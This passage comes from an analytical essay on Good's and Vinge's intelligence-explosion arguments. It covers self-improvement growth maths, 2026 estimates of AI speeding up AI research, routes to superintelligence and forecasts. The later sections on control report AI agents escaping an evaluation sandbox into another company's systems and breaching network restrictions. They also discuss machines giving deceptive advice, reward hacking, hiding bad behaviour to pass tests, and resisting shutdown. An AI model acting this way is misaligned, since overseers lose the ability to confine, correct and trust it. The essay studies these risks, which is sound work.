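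Vinge also described how the loop might fail to start. If single neurons turned out to compute far more than most people believed, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, caused "by our inability to automate the complexity of the design work". In that case, Good's inference would fail at line 4. The scenario also shows that Vinge thought the loop could begin before the first superhuman machine. Engineers in 1993 were already using computers to design computers, and he thought the hardware trend could not continue unless computers took over more of that work.

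### The size of each gain and the length of each round

How quickly self-improvement proceeds depends heavily on premises that Good left out. If, for example, the first redesign takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total time never exceeds four years, however many redesigns there are (2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If every redesign takes two years, ten of them take twenty years, and the total keeps growing without limit.

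The size of the gains matters just as much. If every redesign adds 50%, capability grows exponentially with the number of redesigns. If each gain is half the previous one (50%, 25%, 12.5% and so on), capability rises from 1 to 1.5, 1.88, 2.11 and 2.24, and levels off at about 2.4 times its starting level.

| Gain per redesign | Time per redesign | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% every time | 2 years, then half as long each time | No limit to capability, all within 4 years |
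| 50% every time | 2 years every time | 58 times the start after 20 years, and still growing |
| 50%, then half as large each time | 2 years, then half as long each time | About 2.4 times the start, within 4 years |
| 50%, then half as large each time | 2 years every time | Close to 2.4 times the start after 20 years |

The first row can't be literally true, because by the twenty-first redesign a round would last about one minute. The argument doesn't depend on it being literally true, though, because after twenty redesigns the machine would already be more than 3,000 times as capable as at the start. If building and testing took at least six months in every round, the acceleration would fade and capability would end up growing by 50% every six months or so, which would still be extraordinary.

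Shrinking gains do not always make capability level off, either. If the *n*th redesign adds a gain of 50% divided by *n*, the gains are 50%, 25%, 16.7%, 12.5% and so on, and capability grows without limit. The growth is slow, though, and after a hundred redesigns capability would be only about eleven times its starting level.

Good's argument needs something like the second row. His explosion has to be faster than any science so far, so two years a round might be too slow, but the rounds don't have to keep getting shorter. His conclusion that human intelligence would fall far behind doesn't depend on an explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine by definition far surpasses everyone, so people would be far behind it even if it never designed anything.

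Vinge cannot rely on the definition in this way, since his first superhuman mind might be only a little better than a person. He called superhumanity the essence of the Singularity, but later in the talk he said the essence was "the intellectual runaway". The arrival of a superhuman mind alone doesn't depend on any row of the table. The runaway depends on the first row and also on a short first round, because Vinge wondered what would happen "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the Singularity. If each round takes half as long as the last, the whole series takes twice as long as the first round. To finish the series within a month, the first redesign could take no more than about two weeks.

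Vinge called the process "an exponential runaway", but in the strict sense "exponential" describes the second row. Exponential growth multiplies capability by the same factor in each equal period. If the factor stays the same but the periods get shorter, growth is faster than exponential. Vinge was probably using the word loosely, as most people do, but the two processes would give people very different amounts of warning.

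### Diminishing returns

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's argument and added a premise about the size of the gains, which he called the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can produce one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, the gains never shrink.

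Chalmers thought the most promising way to resist the argument was to deny this thesis. There might be an upper limit to intelligence, or greater intelligence might not bring greater skill at design. Returns might also diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to one of 5% and then one of 2.5%. Good's series of ever better machines would then still be endless, but the machines would level off at about 21% better than the first, which is too small a gain to be an explosion.

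The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that returns probably do diminish and that defenders of the hypothesis have not given enough evidence for the growth they assume. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Part of his case is that good ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. They found that the industry sustained it between 1971 and 2014 only by spending vastly more on research, while the productivity of that research fell about eighteenfold.

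Thorstad also points out that the extra hardware seems to have added little intelligence. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Neil Thompson and colleagues found that exponential improvements in hardware had produced only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

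This second argument depends on the scale. Chess players normally measure strength by ratings, on which equal steps multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in odds. Neither scale is obviously right for intelligence, and it is unclear what "50% more intelligent" would mean. Chalmers's thesis has the same problem.

The argument that ideas get harder to find is more serious, but it overlooks that machines that do research also increase the amount of research. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes the next doubling four times as hard but brings eight times as much research effort. The next doubling then takes half as long, despite steeply diminishing returns. Moore's law never had this advantage, because good ideas do not increase the number of human researchers in the same way. Standard models of economic growth allow this kind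 of acceleration if machines can replace people at most useful tasks and the economy can keep making more machines.

Thorstad could accept all of this, because he treats diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, not as a disproof. Anyone who assumes strong enough growth can derive an explosion. But he asks for evidence that effort would in fact grow faster than difficulty, and Good's "unquestionably" does not provide it.

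### Whether AI now speeds up AI research enough

Some of that evidence now exists, because AI systems do part of the work of improving AI. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) set out what it would take for the loop to sustain itself and compare that with the available figures. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR, which measures what AI systems can do. Cunningham and his co-authors cite Good's sentence as an example of treating full automation as enough for an explosion, and they argue that the explosion may not follow.

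Algorithmic efficiency rises as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with less computing power. Between 2019 and 2026, these discoveries cut the computing power needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of about 700. The self-improvement loop depends on an elasticity, which is the percentage rise in the rate of improvement for each 1% rise in efficiency, with the number of people and chips fixed. The following figures assume that the elasticity stays constant and that the first doubling of efficiency takes two years.

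| Elasticity | Years for each successive doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 … | Ten doublings take about 150 years |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Ten doublings take 20 years |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 … | All doublings finish within about 30 years |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | All doublings finish within 4 years |

Cunningham and colleagues call the acceleration self-sustaining when the value is above 1. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that would become infinite in a finite time. That definition is much closer to Vinge's runaway than to what Good meant by "explosive", so Good's claim could be true in his sense even if no intelligence explosion occurs in theirs. The row for 1.1 also shows that a self-sustaining acceleration can still take decades.

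In established industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1. Estimates for software and AI algorithms also fall short if the only feedback is from old ideas to new ones. AI adds another path, because better algorithms make more capable models and more capable models help to find better algorithms. Whether this is enough depends on the product of three quantities, which has to exceed 1:

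- The return to research is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the economists put it at about 1.
- The effect of efficiency on capability is about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, for each 2.7-fold rise in efficiency.
- The effect of capability on research is the extra research effort that each additional point brings. Almost nobody has measured this.

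The product exceeds 1 if each point on the index adds more than about 15% to research effort (1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15). One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, two Anthropic models, so moving from the first to the second would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive. The choice of index does not matter much, because a different scale would change the second and third quantities in opposite directions. This avoids having to define "50% more intelligent".

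The best available estimate is lower, at about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported that a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. The estimate spreads that fourfold gain over the 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

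Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high. The fourfold figure is the engineers' own estimate, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain comes to about 4% per point. Engineering is also only one part of research, and the rest may not have sped up as much.

But the threshold is uncertain too. The economists assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, while a more recent estimate, which covers the whole process of making a model, is tenfold a year. If that is right and research effort has still only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7%, so the 9% would be enough but 4% would not.

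An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the first eight points added nothing to productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the rate over the second half would be about 19% a point, well above the original threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to be rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a comparison by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, Mythos Preview beat human researchers at AI research decisions 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Both companies were reporting on their own products, so their figures should be treated with some caution, but it seems clear that AI's role in AI research is growing.

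The 6.5-point figure comes from data on training compute, so it also gives a rough check on Good's reply to Bowden. Doubling the compute alone would add about 4.5 points, a little over a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. That is a real improvement, but it hardly looks like the gap between ordinary ability and ultraintelligence. Nobody knows how many points that gap would be, though, so Good's guess might still be right.

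None of these measurements tests Good's inference directly, because he was writing about a machine that is better than everyone at everything. Current systems are uneven, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this can make an acceleration short-lived. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI cuts the computing power needed for one to a hundredth but cannot improve the other, the total falls by slightly less than half. A machine that met Good's definition would improve both, but systems that were very good at optimising algorithms and poor at other things might speed up AI research for a while and still leave most human abilities unmatched.

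Even Good's machine would need chips. So far, many of the best algorithms have helped mainly in very large training runs. In the most extreme version that the economists consider, the machine would spend much of its time waiting for hardware, because a better algorithm adds nothing until there is enough computing power to exploit it, and progress stops if the supply of chips stops.

The machine might be able to pay for the hardware. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this revenue loop can add to the research loop, or even produce an acceleration without it, but they expect the revenue loop to be slower. The machine would have to sell its services, and people would have to build factories and power stations, before it could make full use of its next idea. This process could still transform the world within a few decades,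 which might be fast enough to count as an explosion for Good, but not within the day or two Vinge had in mind.

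## Routes to superhuman intelligence and predicted dates

The self-improvement loop needs a first mind that is better than ours at design to start, and Good and Vinge had different ideas about where it would come from. Good thought one kind of machine was the most likely source and tried to explain how it would think. Vinge named four possible sources without explaining any in much detail, but he thought that having several was a reason for confidence that such a mind would arrive.

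### Good's neural machine

In his 1965 paper, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to be a very large network of artificial neurons, working closely with an ordinary computer that would do the more formal calculations. He based this partly on estimates that the human cortex has about five billion neurons and that electronic parts would be about a million times as fast as the brain's. A machine that imitated the neurons one at a time would therefore be about 5,000 times too slow to match a fully active cortex. He concluded that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", with millions of parts working at once. He qualified this conclusion by noting that neurons are unreliable and that a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

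Good offered his subassembly theory to explain how such a network could think. In this theory, a thought is a large group of neurons, called an assembly, that dominates the cortex for about half a second. The assembly then breaks up, leaving smaller groups, called subassemblies, active for around ten seconds. These subassemblies carry the thought's meaning and help determine which assembly comes next.

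The machine would learn as a child does, through reward and punishment. A connection that had just helped to activate another artificial neuron would have a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and one that had been idle for a while would have a small chance of becoming one step weaker. Good thought that a network could pick up the meanings of words this way, so its designers would not have to solve every problem in the theory of meaning first. He had been less committed to a brain-like machine in his 1962 essay, where he suggested one only in case better programming was not enough.

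If the network can learn meaning for itself, however, it is less clear why its designers need a theory of the brain. Good answered that they would have to choose the right settings for the network, and that theory, speculation and experiment would all help. The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks, so he was right about the general kind of machine. But their developers found the settings mostly by experiment, without using the idea of subassemblies.

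### Vinge's four routes

Vinge dropped the brain theory and listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
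- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Good's 1962 essay contains forerunners of two of these routes. His idea that communicating machines could act as one resembles Vinge's network. He thought that with tight enough communication, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. But Good's machines were intelligent before they were connected, whereas Vinge's network becomes intelligent as it grows, and its users are part of the mind.

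Good's specially bred geniuses are a forerunner of the biological route. He wanted them mainly as a fallback in case machine intelligence had a ceiling, though he added that the geniuses might then find a way past it. Breeding them would also have been slow, since a genius born in the year of Good's essay would have been only sixteen in 1978, the year by which he guessed the machines would arrive.

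Vinge's talk of waking up also implies consciousness, which Good's definition does not require. An ultraintelligent machine could start the self-improvement loop whether or not it was conscious. Vinge took seriously the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer can follow rules for handling symbols without understanding them, and conceded that if Searle was right, "we might never see a Singularity". He conceded too much, because a machine that designed better machines without understanding anything would be just as disruptive. Searle's argument also does not apply to people whose brains biologists had improved.

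### What four routes do to the odds

Vinge called the number of routes "another reason for having confidence that the event will occur". The reasoning is sound if the routes are independent. If each of the four has a 30% chance of success, the chance that all fail is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 76%. Having several routes also brings the date forward. If a single route has a constant chance of success each year and takes thirty years to reach a 30% chance of having succeeded, four such routes together reach 30% in seven and a half years.

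But the routes are not independent. Vinge wrote in 1993 that the first three depend "in large part" on better computer hardware. In notes he added to the talk in 2003, he said the fourth does too, "although in an indirect way". He did not explain the connection, but biologists would presumably need powerful computers to redesign brains.

Suppose the hardware trend has a 50% chance of continuing. If it continues, each route has a 60% chance of succeeding, and if it stops, they all fail. Each route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁴), or about 49%.

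| Number of routes | Chance of success if they are independent | Chance if all depend on one hardware trend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |

If all the routes depend on a shared trend, adding more can never raise the total above 50%. The second route still raises it substantially, but the fourth adds only about two percentage points. If the first three routes depend on hardware and the biological one does not, the total is 63%. Vinge's 2003 note lowers it to 49%.

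These probabilities are invented, and the routes share more than hardware. The 2003 notes also contain what Vinge called the strongest argument against the Singularity, that people might build powerful enough computers but still be unable to organise the parts into a superhuman mind. That failure would block the first route and probably the second, however fast the chips became.

### Intelligence amplification

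Vinge thought that people who imagined superhuman intelligence usually pictured an AI project, and that they were overlooking networks and interfaces. He used "intelligence amplification" for this other approach, in which computers raise human intelligence instead of replacing it. It was already under way in 1993, mostly without its developers noticing. Vinge thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score on any written intelligence test. (If so, the tests are a poor guide to superhumanity, since he did not think that the Singularity had already happened.)

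Vinge considered amplifying human intelligence "a much easier road" than AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind, so adding to a person should be easier than working out what people are and then building a machine to match. He offered two precedents from biology, both of which he called conjectural. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to crystals, and the biologist Lynn Margulis had argued that cooperation between organisms drives evolution. These precedents show how something new might grow out of something old, but they don't show that this is easier than starting afresh.

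His argument is most convincing for the tools that change people least. Building a workstation requires no knowledge of the brain, but its user still reads and types at human speed. Vinge's more ambitious proposals were for direct connections to the brain. He thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second. But engineers would need to know the fine structure of the visual system and to place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely. Direct connections would therefore require quite a lot of the knowledge about the brain that this route was supposed to make unnecessary.

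Adding such a connection to the brain's existing paths would be harder still. Vinge therefore suggested implanting the electrodes while an embryo's brain was developing, and he proposed experiments on animals. Producing a superhuman person this way would take a long time, since a child who received the connection before birth in 2010 would only just be an adult by 2030.

Good also considered very close cooperation between people and computers, but as a stage on the way to the machine. He expected it to produce the best intellectual work until the machine existed, and he also needed it to help raise money. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a person might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars a neuron. He doubted that anyone would provide more than £100 million, a thousandth of what he thought Keynes had been worth. That was about $280 million at the exchange rate of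 the time, enough to pay for less than 1% of the neurons. Good hoped that what people and computers achieved together by about 1980 would persuade donors to give more.

Vinge looked at Good's paper again in 2003 and found it "even more insightful" than the passage he had quoted. In 1993 he had proposed allowing teams of people and computers in chess tournaments, and he now noticed that Good had proposed such teams nearly thirty years earlier. But Good's discussion of chess gives a reason to doubt that a partnership can become superhuman and stay ahead. Good wrote that the computer supplies speed and accuracy and the person supplies imagination, but that much of what takes imagination in an amateur is routine for a master. Programmers can automate what is routine, and as they automate more of the game, the person contributes less, until the computer is effectively playing alone.

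### Why Vinge stopped thinking it was safer

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer, because people would take part in the change instead of watching machines surpass them. By the end of his discussion, he had given up this hope. He was sure only that people should consider his proposals, and that they "may give us more options".

Vinge had two main worries about amplifying human intelligence. One came from an informal reviewer, who pointed out that amplifying individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". (The magazine version makes this point without mentioning the reviewer.) The other was inherited aggression. Vinge thought millions of years of evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly, even in a modern world where losers can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. An amplified person would keep that attitude, so he thought a creature built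 from scratch might be much more benign than one based on "fang and talon".

The worry about an elite depends on amplification being scarce. If it is cheap and spreads quickly, as reading glasses did, the first users will not stay ahead for long, but a short lead could become permanent if each improvement helps its owner get the next one. Vinge also mentioned a version that includes everyone, in which the Internet wakes up along with all of humanity, but he noted that people could see this as a nightmare too.

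The argument from aggression is weaker because Vinge leaves out other traits that evolution gave people, such as affection for their children and some concern for strangers. An amplified person would keep those traits too. A machine without human ancestors would have neither the aggression nor the concern unless its builders supplied them, so it is unclear which approach is safer. Vinge seems to have been unsure as well, since he wrote only that the machine "might possibly" be more benign.

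It may also be impossible to advance one approach without advancing the other. Vinge expected discoveries in AI to help with amplification and vice versa, so anyone who funded better interfaces in the hope of a safer Singularity would probably help the AI projects too.

### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast made in | Author | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Good | A guess of 1978 |
| 1965 | Good | More probable than not within the twentieth century |
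| 1970 | Good | Within a few decades |
| 1993 | Vinge | Within thirty years; a surprise if before 2005 or after 2030 |
| 2003 | Vinge | The 1993 range still reasonable |

Good introduced his guess of 1978 with "For what it is worth". His 1965 forecast that the machine would probably arrive by 2000 is consistent with that guess, but he had probably moved his date later by then. In the 1965 paper he was counting on the partnerships of about 1980 to raise money for further development, so the machine would have to come after them. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, Good (1970) returned to his argument that people would build the machine within a few decades.

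Many others in the field were similarly hopeful. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon as saying in 1957 that there were already machines "that think, that learn, and that create". One possible reason is that some researchers expected to learn fairly easily how the human mind worked. Good was more careful than Simon, but his route also began with a theory of the brain. Even his hardware forecast was too early. He wrote that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, but commercial processors reached that speed only around 2000.

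The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years. A forecast of "thirty years from now" can be repeated indefinitely, so Vinge also gave calendar dates.

Vinge's dates fit the hardware estimates he cited. At an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine, most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers were ten to forty years away from matching the brain's raw power. That range, 2002 to 2032, is very close to Vinge's 2005 to 2030. But Vinge also expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. On that view, 2030 looks too early as a latest date, unless he expected one of the other routes to produce superhuman intelligence first.

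### Signs of failure and the window in 2026

Two minorities at the workshop disagreed with Moravec, in opposite directions. One thought that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. The other thought that single neurons might be so powerful that computers were short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes in about 15 years, in 2007, and the second in about 50, in 2042. If the second group was right, even a steady trend would be too slow for Vinge's window. In that case, Vinge expected the trend to level off in the early 2000s.

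In 2003 Vinge added a sign of failure for software, which was that engineers would be unable to manage ever larger projects. He summed up the result in a half-serious law that the most a software system can achieve rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under this law, making a computer a thousand times as powerful adds only three times as much as making it ten times as powerful. He recommended watching progress on large software projects and progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel systems. The second is very close to what Good had proposed in 1965.

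Hardware did not level off when Vinge said it would in the failure case, and AI companies were still adding computing power in 2026. The software problem he feared also turned out differently, because developers train large networks instead of writing all the rules by hand. His positive signs are harder to use, because ordinary technological progress could also automate increasingly high-level jobs and spread new ideas faster, as he expected. He admitted that ideas might seem to spread faster only because he was losing his imagination with age.

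As of October 2026, Vinge's window has a little over four years left. The thirty years in his abstract ended in March 2023, though he predicted only that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist by then. Cunningham and colleagues' 2026 estimates mostly fall short of a self-sustaining acceleration, but the researchers do not rule one out in the near future. So 2030 remains possible, but their figures do not make it the expected date. Whether Vinge's prediction holds also depends on what counts as the Singularity. In his 2003 notes he allowed for a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or perhaps more than a century, and people living through one might disagree about whether the Singularity had happened yet.

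If 2030 passes without any form of superhuman intelligence, it will be hard to attribute the failure to hardware. In the example with a shared trend, if the trend continues and each of the four routes then has a 60% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. The failure of all four would then suggest that 60% was far too high for each route, or that they share another obstacle, such as the software problem Vinge added in 2003.

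## From a docile adviser to a machine that is not a tool

Neither Good nor Vinge argued at length about whether the first superhuman mind would do as people ask. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, as long as it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Vinge quoted those words and rejected them in one sentence.

### What the proviso requires

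Good made docility a condition of his claim about the last invention. He expected the explosion whether or not anyone could control the machines. A machine that designs better machines can take over every later invention, but if it were unwilling to tell people how to control it, they would still have to invent a method themselves, and they would badly need one. Good hoped the machine would supply that method too.

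This fits Good's plan to have people train the machine like a child. He wanted it to handle ordinary language well so that its instructor could teach it quickly, and "so that later the machine will be able to teach the instructor rapidly". What it taught would include how to keep it under control.

Good did not explain what makes a machine docile, or what people should do if it isn't. The selfish machine that would not design its own replacement is disobedient, but he treated its refusal only as a possible obstacle to progress. A little later he listed some ethical problems, including whether people should dismantle an ultraintelligent machine when it becomes obsolete, but he did not ask whether they would be able to.

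Many later writers leave out the proviso. Barrat complains that they almost always omit it when quoting Good, along with the paper's opening sentence about survival. The version on organism.earth has a full stop after "need ever make", which makes the claim unconditional. But Good himself had repeated the claim without the proviso in his paper's conclusions. Vinge quotes both of Good's passages, so the claim appears with and without the proviso.

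### Whether people could trust the advice

People need the machine's advice because they don't know how to control it, but they can rely on that advice only if the machine is already obedient enough to give it honestly. If it isn't, it may refuse to answer or give them instructions that merely look good, and people who don't know how to control the machine would have trouble recognizing that the instructions are bad.

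The word "enough" keeps this from being completely circular. Answering one question honestly takes less docility than staying under control permanently. A locksmith may be honest enough to tell you which of your locks he could pick, and once you have changed them you depend much less on his honesty. Similarly, people might use a machine's limited docility to make it more lastingly docile, but they would need that limited docility first and couldn't get it by asking the machine for advice.

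Good was a Bayesian statistician, which means that he expressed beliefs as probabilities and revised them as evidence came in. His own method shows how little the advice proves. Suppose people think there is an 80% chance that the machine is docile. If it is docile, it gives good advice. If it isn't, it gives bad advice, which people mistake for good advice with probability *e*. After they have received advice that looks good, the probability that the machine is docile is

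0.8/(0.8 + 0.2*e*).

If people cannot tell bad advice from good, *e* is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. If they catch nine out of ten pieces of bad advice, *e* is 0.1 and the probability rises to about 98%. So the advice is useful mainly where people can check it.

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Good's colleagues at Bletchley Park struggled to find the daily settings of the German Enigma cipher machine, but they could recognize the right ones because those turned a message into readable German. Advice about controlling a superhuman machine has no such simple test. People can try a method on the machine they have, but the method must also work on one that is far more capable and may know which method they are using.

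The proviso also covers only the first machine, and Good declined to guess what principles its successors would follow. If docility has to last through every round of self-improvement, small risks add up. Suppose each docile machine has a 95% chance of producing a docile successor, and lost docility never returns. The chance that ten successors in a row are docile is then about 60%. If each machine's chance is 99%, the result is about 90%.

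However, each machine might be better than the last at passing on its docility, just as it is better at design. If the risk of failure starts at 5% and halves with each generation, the chance that every machine is docile is about 90%, however many generations there are. Good needed the risk to fall in some such way, because the explosion he predicted has no obvious end.

### Rabbits, robins and chimpanzees

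Directly after quoting the proviso, Vinge wrote that the machine Good described would no more be a human tool than people are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Good had not used the word "tool" in the quoted lines. He had asked for a docile adviser, which can have a mind of its own, but Vinge clearly meant to reject the docility as well.

Vinge is right that rabbits, robins and chimpanzees do not control us. But they did not design us, choose our aims, train us, or test several versions of us to find the one that treated them best. The builders of a machine can do all of this, though they may do it badly. Chimpanzees are much closer to us in intelligence than robins are, yet we are no more their tools. The animals' lack of control may therefore come from having had no say in what people want, rather than from the size of the gap in intelligence.

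If the more capable of two parties has been given suitable aims, its ability benefits the other. Evolution, for example, gave parents a strong desire to look after their babies, and the parents' greater intelligence makes them better at it.

Vinge conceded part of this. Later in the talk he wrote that "we are the initiators" and that people have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", which might make the outcome less harmful. Rabbits never had this freedom with humans. He compared setting these conditions to starting an avalanche, where a small push can matter even if nobody knows which push is the right one. Nobody can direct an avalanche once it has started, so Vinge seems to have thought that people could influence the machine beforehand but not command it afterwards. This view is more plausible than the comparison with rabbits, and it is quite close to Good's hope in 1959 that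 people would give the machines the aim of serving them.

A defender of Vinge can reply that designers may fail to give the machine the aims they intend. The philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016), in *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, has a better comparison than the rabbits, although he argues for the other side. Natural selection did shape what people want by making sex pleasurable, which led them to reproduce. But people then invented contraception and kept the pleasure without the children. A machine might likewise find a way to get its reward that its trainers never intended. This is a particular problem for Good, who wanted to train his machine by reward and punishment, because children brought up that way sometimes learn only to avoid getting caught.

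Engineers can notice a failure and change the training, which evolution could not do in response to contraception. But they still have to specify what they want. Agar repeats two of Bostrom's examples of how this can go wrong. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles, and one whose goal is to make them happy might put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains. A very intelligent machine would understand that nobody had meant this, but it might do it anyway.

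### Intelligence and goals

The general version of this point is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) defends with some caveats in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Intelligence and final goals are called "orthogonal", or at right angles, because they can vary largely independently, like positions along the two axes of a graph. If so, people could infer almost nothing about what a machine wants from how intelligent it is.

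The thesis is easiest to accept if intelligence is only skill at finding means to ends, which is how the blog post *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) explains it. The thesis is less obvious if intelligence also includes sound judgement about ends. Good's definition might include such judgement, because moral philosophy is an intellectual activity and his machine would far surpass every philosopher at it. But a person can work out what is right and then not do it, and perhaps a machine could too. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a paper that defends the thesis, cites examples of people whose high intelligence seems to have had little effect on their ethics.

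The thesis contradicts the comforting idea that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to be good. But if almost any goal can accompany high intelligence, so can the goal of helping or obeying people. Vinge therefore cannot infer that a machine would refuse to be a tool merely because it was far more intelligent than its owners.

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, supports Vinge more strongly. Machines with very different final goals would have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. A machine built to prove theorems and one built to make paper clips could both use more resources, and neither could finish its work if people switched it off. People could be an obstacle to either machine even if it had no hostility toward them. If this is right, designers must build docility in deliberately, because many goals unrelated to people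 would still give a machine reasons not to be docile.

Agar thinks Bostrom gives no good reason to expect that progress in AI will produce a superintelligence with the goal of wiping people out, though he accepts that people could probably do little to stop one. He expects machines to become capable of independent action gradually, so the first ones will be clumsy and people will notice their bad aims early. A cleaning robot that rams people is easy to spot, and a machine that studied cancer and then decided to cause it would need to predict how people would react when a computer suddenly recommended tobacco and sunbeds. Like Good, Agar expects the solution to the control problem to come from progress in AI, so he concludes that delaying AI would also delay the solution.

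This depends a lot on speed. If the self-improvement loop runs as fast as Vinge thought, the machine may be clumsy only briefly. Agar also expected programmers to rewrite "any offending lines of code", but the leading AI systems are now trained neural networks, in which no single line contains the bad aim. Engineers have to train the behaviour out and then test whether it has gone, and a machine that had only learned to hide it might pass the test.

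### Vinge's quarrel with Drexler

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on building things atom by atom, agreed with Vinge that superhuman intelligence would arrive soon and would threaten the existing order. But he thought people could restrain such machines with rules or physical confinement, examine their output and use it safely. This approach avoids one difficulty with Good's proviso, because people would set the limits before they asked the machine for advice.

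Vinge thought physical confinement was "intrinsically impractical", because a mind that thought much faster than its keepers would eventually find a way out. Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 give him some support. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, a group of the company's AI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a separate incident, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions. These agents got out even though they did not far surpass everyone at everything. But engineers can close a gap once they find it, so the incidents don't establish Vinge's stronger claim that confinement could never be relied on.

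Vinge had a different objection to rules, which he compared to the laws in Isaac Asimov's stories that forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. He thought that any rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous machine. Only the second claim depends on the competition premise.

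Some rules certainly make a machine less capable. A machine that has to ask permission before every step will be slower than one that doesn't. But people do not always want the more capable machine. No haulier would buy a lorry without brakes, even though it would be lighter and cheaper. Most owners would similarly prefer a machine that did what they asked to a slightly cleverer one that did something else. Vinge's argument is stronger for rules that mainly protect other people, since an owner might gain by dropping those.

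The argument also assumes that rules hold back a mind that would otherwise do something else. A machine that wanted to help people would not lose ability in this way. Vinge found the idea attractive. He imagined "a willing slave" with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free. After "safe wish" he added "(whatever that means)", so he had noticed how hard it would be to specify the right aims. The magazine version omits this passage and gives only the argument about rules. He did not explain in either version why competition would rule out a willing machine. Perhaps he thought making it willing would take time and money, which a less careful rival could save.

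Drexler later proposed a different arrangement, which the Effective Altruism Forum's profile *Eric Drexler* calls Comprehensive AI Services. Many AI systems would each do a bounded task, replacing one machine with broad aims of its own. One system might design chips while another tested them. Together they could match Good's machine, and perhaps run the self-improvement loop, without any single machine that people had to make docile. This answers Vinge better than rules do, because each system could be as good as possible at its own job.

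The main doubt is whether the systems would stay separate and whether safe parts would make a safe whole. Anthropic's alignment researchers studied teams of AI agents working towards a common goal and found that their solutions were more effective than those of individual agents, but less aligned with what people wanted. Agents that work as a team are not quite what Drexler proposed, so the result does not refute him. It also raises doubts about Agar's hope that a community of AI systems would restrain its badly behaved members.

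### Obedience in the AI systems of 2026

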